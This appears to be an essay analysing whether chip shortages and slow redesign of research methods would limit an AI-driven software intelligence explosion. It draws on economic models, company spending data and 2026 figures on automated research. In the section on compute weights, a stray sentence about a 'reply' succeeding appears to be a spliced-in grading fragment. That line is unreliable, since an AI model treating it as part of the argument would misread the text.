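An AI laboratory that suddenly had a thousand times as much cognitive labor would have to invent its own way of using it. It would have no one to copy, whereas factory owners could eventually adopt the layouts that others had worked out for electric motors. The laboratory would presumably give the job to its automated researchers. Adaptation would then require both thought and experiments, like any other research project.

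If automated researchers speed up everything else a laboratory does, they should also speed up its redesign. But if a shortage of chips limits them to five times today's pace, it may limit the redesign to that pace as well. Several economic models from 2025 and 2026 help determine which effect matters more. None explicitly includes an adaptation period, but combining their equations with assumed numbers gives a rough estimate of its length.

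### How many researchers can work at once

Models of an intelligence explosion usually allow for some wasted effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, parallel researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. But every doubling raises the rate by the same proportion, so a laboratory with enough researchers could advance at any speed.

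Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and a large gain probably takes several such rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology*. It includes anything that lets researchers divide up a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. His example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

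In Trammell's model, effective research is limited by either raw inputs, such as researchers, or the parallelization technology needed to organize them, whichever is scarcer. He thinks raw inputs were usually scarcer in the past because parallelization technology improved quickly enough to keep up with them. It might not keep up if the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold.

He distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as effective research inputs, it never limits progress and the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

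An example with made-up numbers shows how much these cases differ. Suppose software efficiency first doubles in two months, each doubling also doubles the number of automated researchers, and each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last. The 1.41 figure corresponds to two software doublings per doubling of research effort, the top of the range that Eth and Davidson use for fixed hardware. Seventeen doublings are slightly more than the 100,000-fold rise in Davidson's definition of an explosion. They take about 7 months if all the new researchers are useful, and about 12 months if each doubling of software raises the number who can usefully work at once by only 68%. If it raises that number by 41%, every doubling takes two months and all 17 take nearly three years.

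Trammell names two bottlenecks for AI research in particular. One is that experiments have *serial depth*, meaning that a training run consists partly of computations that can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips let researchers run more experiments in parallel, but shortening each experiment takes a technological advance such as faster chips. Researchers also can't try every possible model at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings. A device that stored them all with today's technology would be too big for light to have crossed it since the universe began.

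The other bottleneck is coordination. A million automated researchers are useful only if they can avoid making the same plans, learn from each other's results, spread out across the promising directions and combine their work.

Trammell concedes that coordination may become much easier as soon as machines take over research. New AI instances can start with identical weights and contexts, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. He therefore expects that switching from human to machine researchers could cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together, though he adds that this number would still be limited.

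A large jump might be enough for an explosion lasting about a year. In the made-up example, suppose the jump lets a laboratory use a thousand times its initial number of researchers, and the limit then rises by only 41% per doubling. The limit doesn't bind until the tenth doubling, and the whole series again takes about 7 months. By then, however, software is doubling every two days, which leaves no time for a week-long experiment. Serial depth therefore looks like the harder of the two bottlenecks to remove when the chips are fixed. A better-organized team can't make the same computation run faster, although a laboratory can shorten an experiment by making it smaller, stopping it early or using a more efficient algorithm.

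Automation also changes more than the number of researchers. Trammell points out that individual AIs could develop better research judgment much faster than people do, and that they presumably won't leave to start competitors. They could eventually be more varied in their thinking than a human team, too, but at present they are much less varied, because copies of one model share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Making the copies differ usefully would take investment in fine-tuning and in systems that keep learning, so it is part of the work of adaptation.

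*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the stronger claim that producing new insights is fundamentally serial, so adding more AI agents doesn't help at all, though faster thinking would. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of insights into less than four days. The claim that more agents don't help seems too strong, since two researchers can pursue different ideas at the same time. But it is a useful warning about figures such as the 900-fold increase in Davidson and Houlden's forecast, which comes from 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast. If only speed counted, the increase would be 30-fold. With rigid methods (ρ = −0.4), that would lower the speed-up only from 4.8 to 3.2. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the speed-up would fall from 30 to 5.5, so the researchers would gain much less from having adapted.

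### How long a redesign might take

This example assumes that people working at today's pace would need 60 months to redesign AI research around abundant labor, and that the redesign needs compute and labor in the same proportions as other AI research. Nobody has measured how long the redesign would take. The 60 months is a round number, much shorter than the 15 years that adjustment takes in León-Ledesma and Satchi's model of the US economy. With a thousand times the labor and ρ = −0.4, the formula in Davidson's Forethought note gives a 4.9-fold speed-up, so the redesign takes about 12 months. With ρ = −0.2, it takes a little under 6 months. If people would have needed 15 years, the redesign takes about three years at the 4.9-fold pace.

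During the redesign, a laboratory's ordinary research would also run at 4.9 times today's pace, so by the end the laboratory would have made five years' worth of software progress. At the recent rate of half an order of magnitude a year, that is 2.5 orders of magnitude, half of what Davidson's definition requires.

Twelve months is probably too long on these assumptions, because it is calculated as if the redesign were useless until complete. A laboratory would adopt each new method as it arrived and use it to find the next. If the pace starts at 4.9 times today's, rises by the same percentage with each month's worth of redesign completed, and ends at 31.6 times today's (the Cobb-Douglas value for a thousandfold increase in labor), the redesign takes about five and a half months.

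A different calculation separates thinking from waiting. If W is the number of months spent waiting for experiments and AIs think *s* times as fast as people, the redesign takes

$$T = W + \frac{60 - W}{s}$$

If 12 of the 60 months are spent waiting and thinking runs 50 times faster, the 48 months of thought shrink to about one, the waiting stays the same, and the total is about 13 months. If only 1.2 of the 60 months are spent waiting, the total is about 2.4 months. Speeding up thinking further would save at most about another month in either case, because even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 12 or 1.2 months of waiting.

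Davidson's "days or weeks" is hard to get from this formula. At 50 times human speed, 60 months of thought take five weeks, even with no waiting for experiments. The redesign could be finished in two weeks only if people could complete it in less than two years of pure thought, or if many copies could divide the work. Dividing the work is realistic for some tasks, such as writing software tools, where the copies can work on different tools.

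The most important number is therefore the share of redesign time spent waiting, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Automated researchers could reduce it by running tests in parallel, provided there are enough chips and the tests don't depend on each other's results. If a new method needs ten week-long rounds of testing, each building on the last, the testing takes ten weeks however many researchers are involved.

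### Whether redesign needs much compute

The 12-month estimate assumes that redesigning research is as hungry for compute as research itself. If it needs mostly thought, the ceiling on ordinary research hardly applies to it. The CES formula can represent this with a lower weight on compute. With ρ kept at −0.4 and a thousand times the labor, the results are:

| Weight on compute in the redesign | Speed-up | Time for a 60-month redesign |
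|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 12 months |
| 0.2 | 32 | 1.9 months |
| 0.1 | 103 | 18 days |

The reply succeeds if its factual claims are correct. A redesign could be finished in weeks, even with the pessimistic value of ρ, if it depended on compute only a fifth as much as Davidson assumes AI research in general does.

Some parts of the redesign don't require a large training run, including watching experiments, checking code, and writing tools to coordinate the automated researchers. The researchers could also check a company's records of past training runs to see which small experiments would have predicted the results of large ones.

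The light parts may not be the ones that remove the ceiling. Better coordination lets a laboratory use more labor, but when σ is below 1, adding labor eventually stops helping. To raise the ceiling, researchers have to learn more from each unit of compute. They can do this partly by stopping bad runs early. If half of experimental compute now goes to runs that a careful observer would have stopped, stopping them doubles the ceiling, but only once. Larger gains have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from smaller experiments, and researchers then have to check that the results hold at larger scales.

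There is some evidence that such checks take a lot of compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) summarizes his team's research at the University of Chicago as suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that add most to capabilities at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This research concerns improvements to AI models, not to the way people study them, so it doesn't refute the reply. But a rule for predicting large runs from small ones is useful only if it works for the improvements that matter most, and if those show their value only at scale, testing the rule will take large runs.

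A laboratory would probably finish the light part of its redesign within weeks and the heavy part in several months or longer. The speed of the light part is a poor predictor of when the ceiling will lift.

### Why a slow redesign may only delay an explosion

A software intelligence explosion depends on the research methods behind it, so a laboratory isn't racing to change its methods before the explosion ends. If existing methods are good enough for an explosion, nobody needs to adapt them, and if they aren't, the explosion can't finish until better methods are found.

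On the earlier figures, a laboratory with a thousand times the labor and methods that were flexible from the first day would make ten years of software progress, or five orders of magnitude, in just under four months. If it first had to spend 12 months redesigning its methods, while progressing at 4.9 times today's pace, it would make half of that progress during the redesign and the other half in the following two months. That would take about 14 months in total, about ten months longer than with flexible methods. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the growth of the AI workforce as software improves, which partly offset each other.

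Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the same two questions more generally. His model has a *recursive reproduction number*, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If it is above 1, the effects of a small improvement compound from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they die away. Higher baseline research productivity can speed up progress without moving the number across 1. Burtsev lists the length of the development cycle as a separate quantity to measure. At a reproduction number of 1.2, the effect of an improvement grows about sixfold in ten cycles, whether a cycle takes a month or a year. Slow adaptation would therefore delay an explosion if it only lengthened the cycles, but to prevent one it would have to keep the reproduction number below 1.

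A delay can still change the outcome. Treating the stock of chips as fixed is an approximation that gets worse every month. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory that took 12 months to adapt might have three times as many chips by the end, so any explosion that followed would no longer be driven purely by software. Governments and competitors would also have an extra year to act.

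The argument also assumes that redesigned research methods would be good enough. If labor can't replace compute even with the best methods anyone can find, no explosion follows, however long the laboratory spends adapting. Whether an explosion eventually happens depends on the long-run elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, while the adaptation period mostly affects when.

### What the long run has to look like

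Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out which elasticities permit an explosion. They write the rate at which algorithms improve as

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\varphi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F is a CES function of research compute K and cognitive labor L. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. When it is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ sets the penalty for duplicated work, with 1 meaning no penalty.

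Once an AI can replace a human researcher, labor becomes

$$L = H + \frac{A K_{inf}}{c}$$

where H is the human staff, K_inf is the compute that runs automated researchers, and c is the compute each one needs. Better algorithms therefore increase labor, which produces better algorithms. Everything else stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in A, and find that it requires:

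| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Here γ is the weight on compute. When σ is below 1, growing labor pushes F towards its ceiling, and F stops contributing to acceleration. Growth can then accelerate forever only if discoveries make further percentage improvements easier. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion. When σ is 1, F equals K^γ L^(1−γ), so growing labor still helps, but only in proportion to its exponent, 1−γ. When σ is above 1, labor can fully replace compute, and γ drops out.

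These are conditions for growth that continues without limit, so they are stricter than Davidson's definition. With ρ at −0.1, σ is 0.91 and there is no explosion in Whitfill and Wu's sense unless φ exceeds 1, but the ceiling is still about a thousand times today's pace. A laboratory could therefore make decades of progress in a year before the ceiling noticeably slowed it.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a similar feedback loop, in which AI labor equals compute multiplied by software efficiency. It calls the result a "labour explosion" because the AIs become more numerous but not more intelligent. It describes this as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter. That argument is fair with respect to intelligence, but it doesn't address a shortage of experiments, which the model can't represent because it uses compute only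 to run researchers.

### Why an elasticity of 1 may not be enough

Davidson's argument about adaptation ends with σ at 1, where the hard ceiling disappears. But the middle row of the table still contains a penalty for fixed compute, and the penalty may be large. Rearranging the condition gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi} > 1$$

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is the *return to research*, Eth and Davidson's measure of how many times software doubles when research effort doubles. When compute is fixed, only labor's share of that return counts.

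Economists can estimate γ from spending, because a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to its effect on output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models, leaving about two thirds for compute and other costs. If γ is two thirds, fixing the stock of chips cuts the return to a third of its value, so an explosion needs a return above 3 before the cut, instead of above 1.

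Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A third of that is far too low for an explosion. A third of Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 is 0.3 to 1.3, so an explosion would happen only if the return were near the top of the reduced range. Eth and Davidson make a smaller correction for fixed hardware, which corresponds to a compute share of one half.

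The optimistic view of adaptation faces a more serious problem than slow redesign. Even if automated researchers adapted in an afternoon and raised σ to 1, the process could still fizzle out. To prevent that, they would also have to lower γ by finding methods that depend less on compute. With γ at one third, a return of 1.5 would be enough to sustain the process. We can't infer from current spending how low γ could go, because that spending reflects methods companies chose while researchers were scarce and the supply of chips was growing quickly.

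The calculation also counts automated researchers without accounting for how capable they are. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

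Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with experience at Anthropic. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity, which averages about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the average may be lower. But the benefit was rising over the period this average covers, and they don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

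The shortage of chips could stop that rise. If labor is a poor substitute for compute, experiments become the bottleneck, each further gain in capability adds less to research, and the percentage per point falls. If research methods adapted successfully, the percentage would keep rising, or at least stop falling, as the ratio of labor to compute increased.

### What a fixed ceiling leaves out

A CES function gives the pace of progress for given amounts of labor and compute at one moment, but an explosion depends on how each month's discoveries change what a laboratory can do the next month. A laboratory that can advance at most 5.7 times as fast as today with its present tools might have a much higher limit after a year at that speed. So even an accurate estimate of σ isn't enough on its own to determine whether an explosion would occur.

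Whitfill and Wu partly meet this objection by putting the CES function inside a growth equation, but they let better algorithms increase only one of its inputs, labor. Davidson argues in the Forethought note that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they increase effective experimental compute by the same factor as labor, both inputs grow in proportion to A. This CES function doubles its output when both inputs double, so F also grows in proportion to A, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1. The disputed elasticity of substitution, σ, no longer matters because neither input is scarce relative to the other.

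Each doubling of software efficiency could easily increase the number of useful experiments, but by less than double. When σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly eventually determines how fast research progresses. With a return to research of 2 and no penalty for duplicated work, an explosion requires each doubling of software efficiency to raise the number of useful experiments by more than 41%. The same threshold applies to parallelization technology in the earlier example with 17 doublings, because in both cases an explosion is possible only if the slower input improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

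Whitfill and Wu build a second version of their model for the sceptics' case, in which only near-frontier experiments count. They replace research compute with the number of such experiments:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{res}}{K_{tra}}$$

K_res is the compute for research and K_tra is the compute for training. Better algorithms stretch both equally and so cancel out. The factor *x* measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run, *x* is 1,000. (Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from company data for both versions, with contradictory results.)

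Their *x* gives adaptation a precise meaning. A single improvement in extrapolation raises the ceiling once but does not change the condition for endless acceleration, which would require *x* to keep growing as the AIs improved. Davidson's definition of an explosion requires much less, only a pace ten times today's for a year. With ρ at −0.4, a single tenfold improvement in *x* would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to 57 times today's pace, so one successful redesign could be enough.

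### Changing what researchers look for

So far, adapting has meant finding better ways to test ideas. A laboratory with fixed chips might also have to look for different ideas. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. They illustrate an extreme form of this with a simple equation for capability,

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where T is the compute for a training run. If T is 100 and A is 10, capability is 1,000. Improving the algorithms tenfold raises it to 10,000. Improving them another tenfold does nothing, because the training run is too small to use them. If real progress worked this way, automated researchers on fixed chips would soon be producing excellent algorithms for computers that nobody had.

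Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept making the runs larger. If compute had been scarce, researchers would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to validate them. AIs that had to improve themselves on fixed compute might instead develop algorithms that made ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this *directed technical change*, and it resembles the burst of energy-saving invention that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement may still be possible, but only if research shifts in this way. They don't estimate how long the shift would take, and they suggest that future models include directed technical change.

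Progress could also speed up and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and they show why this would cause "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two necessary processes, each using a share of the total compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating that process's compute use would double overall efficiency if it accounted for half the total, and raise efficiency tenfold if it accounted for 90%. The other process would then account for all the remaining compute, so AI could produce no further gains. They would expect the largest early gains where testing an idea takes little compute, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and smaller ones where testing takes a lot, such as designing new architectures. During a spurt, a laboratory could easily believe that it had solved its compute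 problem when it had only exhausted the ideas that took little compute to test.

Whether a brief acceleration continues depends on how soon AI starts to ease the bottlenecks that limit it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as task automation advances fast enough. In one of their simulations, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. That model includes an economic feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research, so it describes a slower and broader process than a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Automating a task removes a bottleneck only if the bottleneck was a shortage of labor. A shortage of chips will still delay experiments after AI has automated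 every job in the laboratory, unless someone finds a way to learn the same things from smaller experiments.

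## What AI companies' spending and staffing records show

AI companies have divided their spending between researchers and chips for more than a decade, while chips became far cheaper relative to people. Their choices are evidence of how easily labor replaces compute in AI research itself, so there is no need to infer this from factories. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published figures on how much research work they were handing to AI. These figures are more direct evidence of how quickly a laboratory can change the way it works.

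### One history, two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of this kind in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They gathered yearly figures through 2024 for DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). Their main regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and assume that AI contributed no research labor of its own before 2025.

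If companies get their research done as cheaply as they can, σ determines how much more compute per employee they buy when chips become cheaper relative to staff:

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate of σ comes from changes within companies over time and not from differences between them.

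This regression gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute per employee rose so much that companies spent more and more on chips relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. If labor and compute were complements, spending on chips should have fallen relative to wages. Taken at face value, an estimate of 2.58 means that a fixed stock of chips puts no ceiling on research output.

To count only near-frontier experiments, Whitfill and Wu add one variable to the regression, the logarithm of training compute. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but zero is well within the margin of error, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu also calculate a wider standard error of 0.42 to allow for guesswork in the data. Even with that error,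 the top of the 95% range is only about 0.72, which corresponds to a ceiling of just under 6 times today's pace.

### Why one added variable flips the answer

The largest training runs grew faster than chip prices fell, so a test run at 1% of the frontier size cost more every year.

A made-up example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose that over ten years chips become 10 times cheaper relative to wages, training compute and research compute both grow 1,000-fold, and the staff grows 2.6-fold. Compute per employee has risen about 380-fold in response to a tenfold fall in price, which gives σ = 2.58. But a near-frontier experiment now takes 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company can run the same number of these experiments as before, so the number per employee has fallen 2.6-fold in response to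 a 100-fold rise in price, which gives σ = 0.21.

Both calculations describe the same company behavior but make different assumptions about what researchers need from their chips. If a test of a given size is as informative now as it was ten years ago, compute has become abundant and companies have made full use of it. But if tests must grow along with frontier models, companies have been spending more and more just to maintain the same capacity for research.

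Whitfill and Wu see advantages in each version. They have better data for the raw-compute version, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should have left the coefficient on prices unchanged. Instead, the coefficient collapsed. This seems to be a strong argument for the near-frontier-experiments version, though it depends on how they measured research compute.

### What counts as research compute

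Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and every year, adding up the training compute of each company's known models and dividing by three.

Training compute is therefore on both sides of the second regression, as the added variable and, divided by three, as part of the quantity to be explained. Any error or sudden jump in it affects both sides, so the coefficient on prices could collapse even if raw compute were the right input. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, because research compute is always a third of training compute, so only headcount can vary. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true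 ratio changed over time.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. That 9:1 ratio of experiments to final training is 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. You counts training as experimental if it did not directly affect the weights of a public product. The one-to-three ratio comes from dividing spending into "research" and "training", and a training budget can include many runs that never become products. OpenAI reportedly spent about $3 billion on training compute in 2024, which one critic of the paper calculated would pay for 50 models the size of GPT-4. Both figures can therefore be right. But Whitfill and Wu apply the ratio from the spending report to a list of known models,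 which is much closer to You's narrow category of final training runs. The same critic calculated that their method implies OpenAI used about $30 million of research compute, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024.

An error of that size matters only if it changes over time, because an error that is the same every year only shifts the constant. If research compute in the made-up example had grown only a third as much as training compute, the near-frontier elasticity would be 0.45 instead of 0.21, and the raw-compute elasticity would be 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues mention similar splits at Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 models, but these are also recent, so they don't show which way the ratio moved over the decade.

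The definition also affects the weight given to compute. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024. If it spent $1 billion on research compute, compute was 59% of the research budget. If 90% of the combined $4 billion for research and training went to experiments, compute's share was 84%. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where only labor's share of the return to research counts, an explosion would need a return of about 2.4 with the 59% share and about 6 with the 84% share.

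### How stable the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions on smaller samples and with other methods. The table gives standard errors in parentheses.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
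| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is fair for near-frontier experiments, where every estimate is close to zero or below it. But the description is too generous for raw compute, because calculating the price of compute differently lowers σ from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89). With σ at 0.89, the ceiling is still about 300 times today's pace, which would leave room for an explosion by Davidson's definition. In the data from 2020 onwards, the raw-compute estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

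Better algorithms are another reason to think 2.58 is too high. If they reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson argues, the effective price of compute fell faster than the price of chips. In the made-up example, a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency over the ten years would mean a 10,000-fold fall in the effective price and a 380,000-fold rise in effective compute per employee, which gives σ = 1.4. This kind of correction moves the estimate closer to 1 but can't take it below that.

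The other data are rough too. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The chip prices are rental rates, based on guesses about which chips each company used. Companies may also have bought more compute for reasons unrelated to its price, such as the discovery that larger models worked better and attracted investors. I put little weight on either number. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

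### An argument from eight orders of magnitude

In an online discussion of Davidson's note, one commenter made a cruder argument that doesn't rely on regression. The compute available for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, while the labor devoted to frontier AI research had grown by perhaps three or four. If labor and compute were poor substitutes, research progress should have come to depend only on whichever grew more slowly.

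Suppose ρ in the CES formula is −0.4, and labor and compute matter equally today. Then in 2012, with a hundred-millionth of today's compute and a thousandth of today's labor, doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 1%. If the two mattered equally in 2012 instead, doubling compute today would barely speed up progress, and companies would hardly be so eager to buy more. Neither result is believable, but the argument is much weaker against a ρ of −0.1. With that value, if the two inputs matter equally today, labor accounted for about a quarter of their combined effect in 2012.

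Davidson found this persuasive for raw compute and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. He found it less persuasive if the limiting input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which he guessed had fallen slightly over the past decade. Labor had grown perhaps a hundredfold, which he reduced to tenfold to allow for duplicated work and less able recruits. If labor and experiments mattered equally at the start, a tenfold rise in labor at ρ = −0.4 would lower labor's share from 50% to 28%. Davidson thought it roughly realistic that compute would be the tighter constraint by now but extra researchers would still be useful. Measuring compute by near-frontier experiments also explains why companies spend so much on chips as chips get cheaper, since companies have to buy more just to run the same number of these experiments.

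The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources, staffed by aliens who think ten times slower than people and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would presumably progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps at a tenth of the speed. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if making researchers faster and better stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

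Davidson replied that the aliens would be too slow to write the code for all the experiments their chips could run, so labor would be their bottleneck. Human researchers ask for more compute, which shows that their laboratories are already past the point where labor is the bottleneck. But he conceded that even the aliens could probably use more chips, for example to search automatically through network designs. He called the thought experiment probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version.

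I think the commenter has the stronger case on raw compute. A ρ of −0.4 between labor and chips in general is very hard to reconcile with the past decade, so the sceptics' case has to rest on near-frontier experiments. The history is less informative about those than either side would like, because the number of such experiments barely changed. Another participant noted that if a company spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million, and also raises its research budget a hundredfold, it can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size. If companies did roughly that, their steady progress is little evidence of how they would cope with too few experiments.

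### Why yearly records cannot time the adaptation

Whitfill and Wu's regressions compare a company's compute per employee in one year with prices in the same year. But a company's mix of people and chips in 2022 also depends on prices in 2019, when it hired some of those people and chose some of its methods. Compute became cheaper relative to wages for most of the period, so the regressions can't distinguish an immediate response to this year's price fall from a delayed response to earlier ones. Their estimate of σ is therefore some blend of the short-run and long-run elasticities, like the estimate León-Ledesma and Satchi got from their artificial economy.

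Chirinko and Mallick's filter for slow movements needs a long data series. DeepMind's, the longest for any AI company, covers 11 years, barely more than one of the eight-year cycles they used as a cutoff. Adding earlier years' prices to the regression wouldn't solve this, because 27 observations are too few to separate the effects of prices that move so smoothly.

Between 2014 and 2024, the companies learned to use more and more compute per researcher. In a software intelligence explosion, they would have to manage with a thousandth as much. The two adjustments are symmetric in the CES formula, but experience with using more chips might not teach anyone how to work with far fewer.

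### How quickly AI took over research work in 2026

The companies' recent statements give a better idea of speed. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new family of models, the share of the company's research compute going to "internal coding inference" grew 100-fold in six months. Internal coding inference means running AI models that do coding work for OpenAI's own staff, so "research compute" here includes chips that supply labor as well as chips that run experiments. OpenAI doesn't give the starting or final share, but the starting share must have been 1% or less, since a share can't exceed 100%. On average, the share doubled about every four weeks. Over the same period, AI agents inside the company increased their use of tokens (the units of text a model processes) about 22-fold.

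Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude models rated the work themselves, and people supervised it, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but a rise of roughly this size in six months is still very fast.

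Factories took decades to make good use of electric motors. AI laboratories, even while people still run them, evidently avoid most of the delays that slow other firms.

But these figures mainly describe AI taking over work from people. A company can hand a quarter of its research to Claude and still test every idea in the same way, on the same number of chips, just as a factory could replace its steam engine with one large motor and keep the old layout. The 2026 figures are good evidence that adopting automated labor takes months, but much weaker evidence about how long it takes to redesign research so that it needs fewer or smaller experiments.

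### From more work to faster progress

OpenAI warns in its GPT‑5.6 announcement that its adoption figures do not measure research progress on their own. Neither does code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, modeled what this might mean for a researcher's total output. If a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled that output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Code is only part of research, and people may merge lower-value code when it takes almost no effort to write.

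OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that the model rewrote much of the low-level code that runs the company's products. This and other improvements to that code cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, so the same budget pays for 25% more use. GPT‑5.6 also designed and ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that drafts text for the main model to check, and made text generation over 15% more efficient.

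In these cases AI labor did take the place of chips, and OpenAI can now run more automated researchers on the hardware it has. But the tests in this work need little compute and return results quickly, so we can infer little from it about experiments that need a sizeable fraction of a frontier training run. Some of these gains also have a low limit. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, further optimization can at most double its performance.

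METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure progress itself. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

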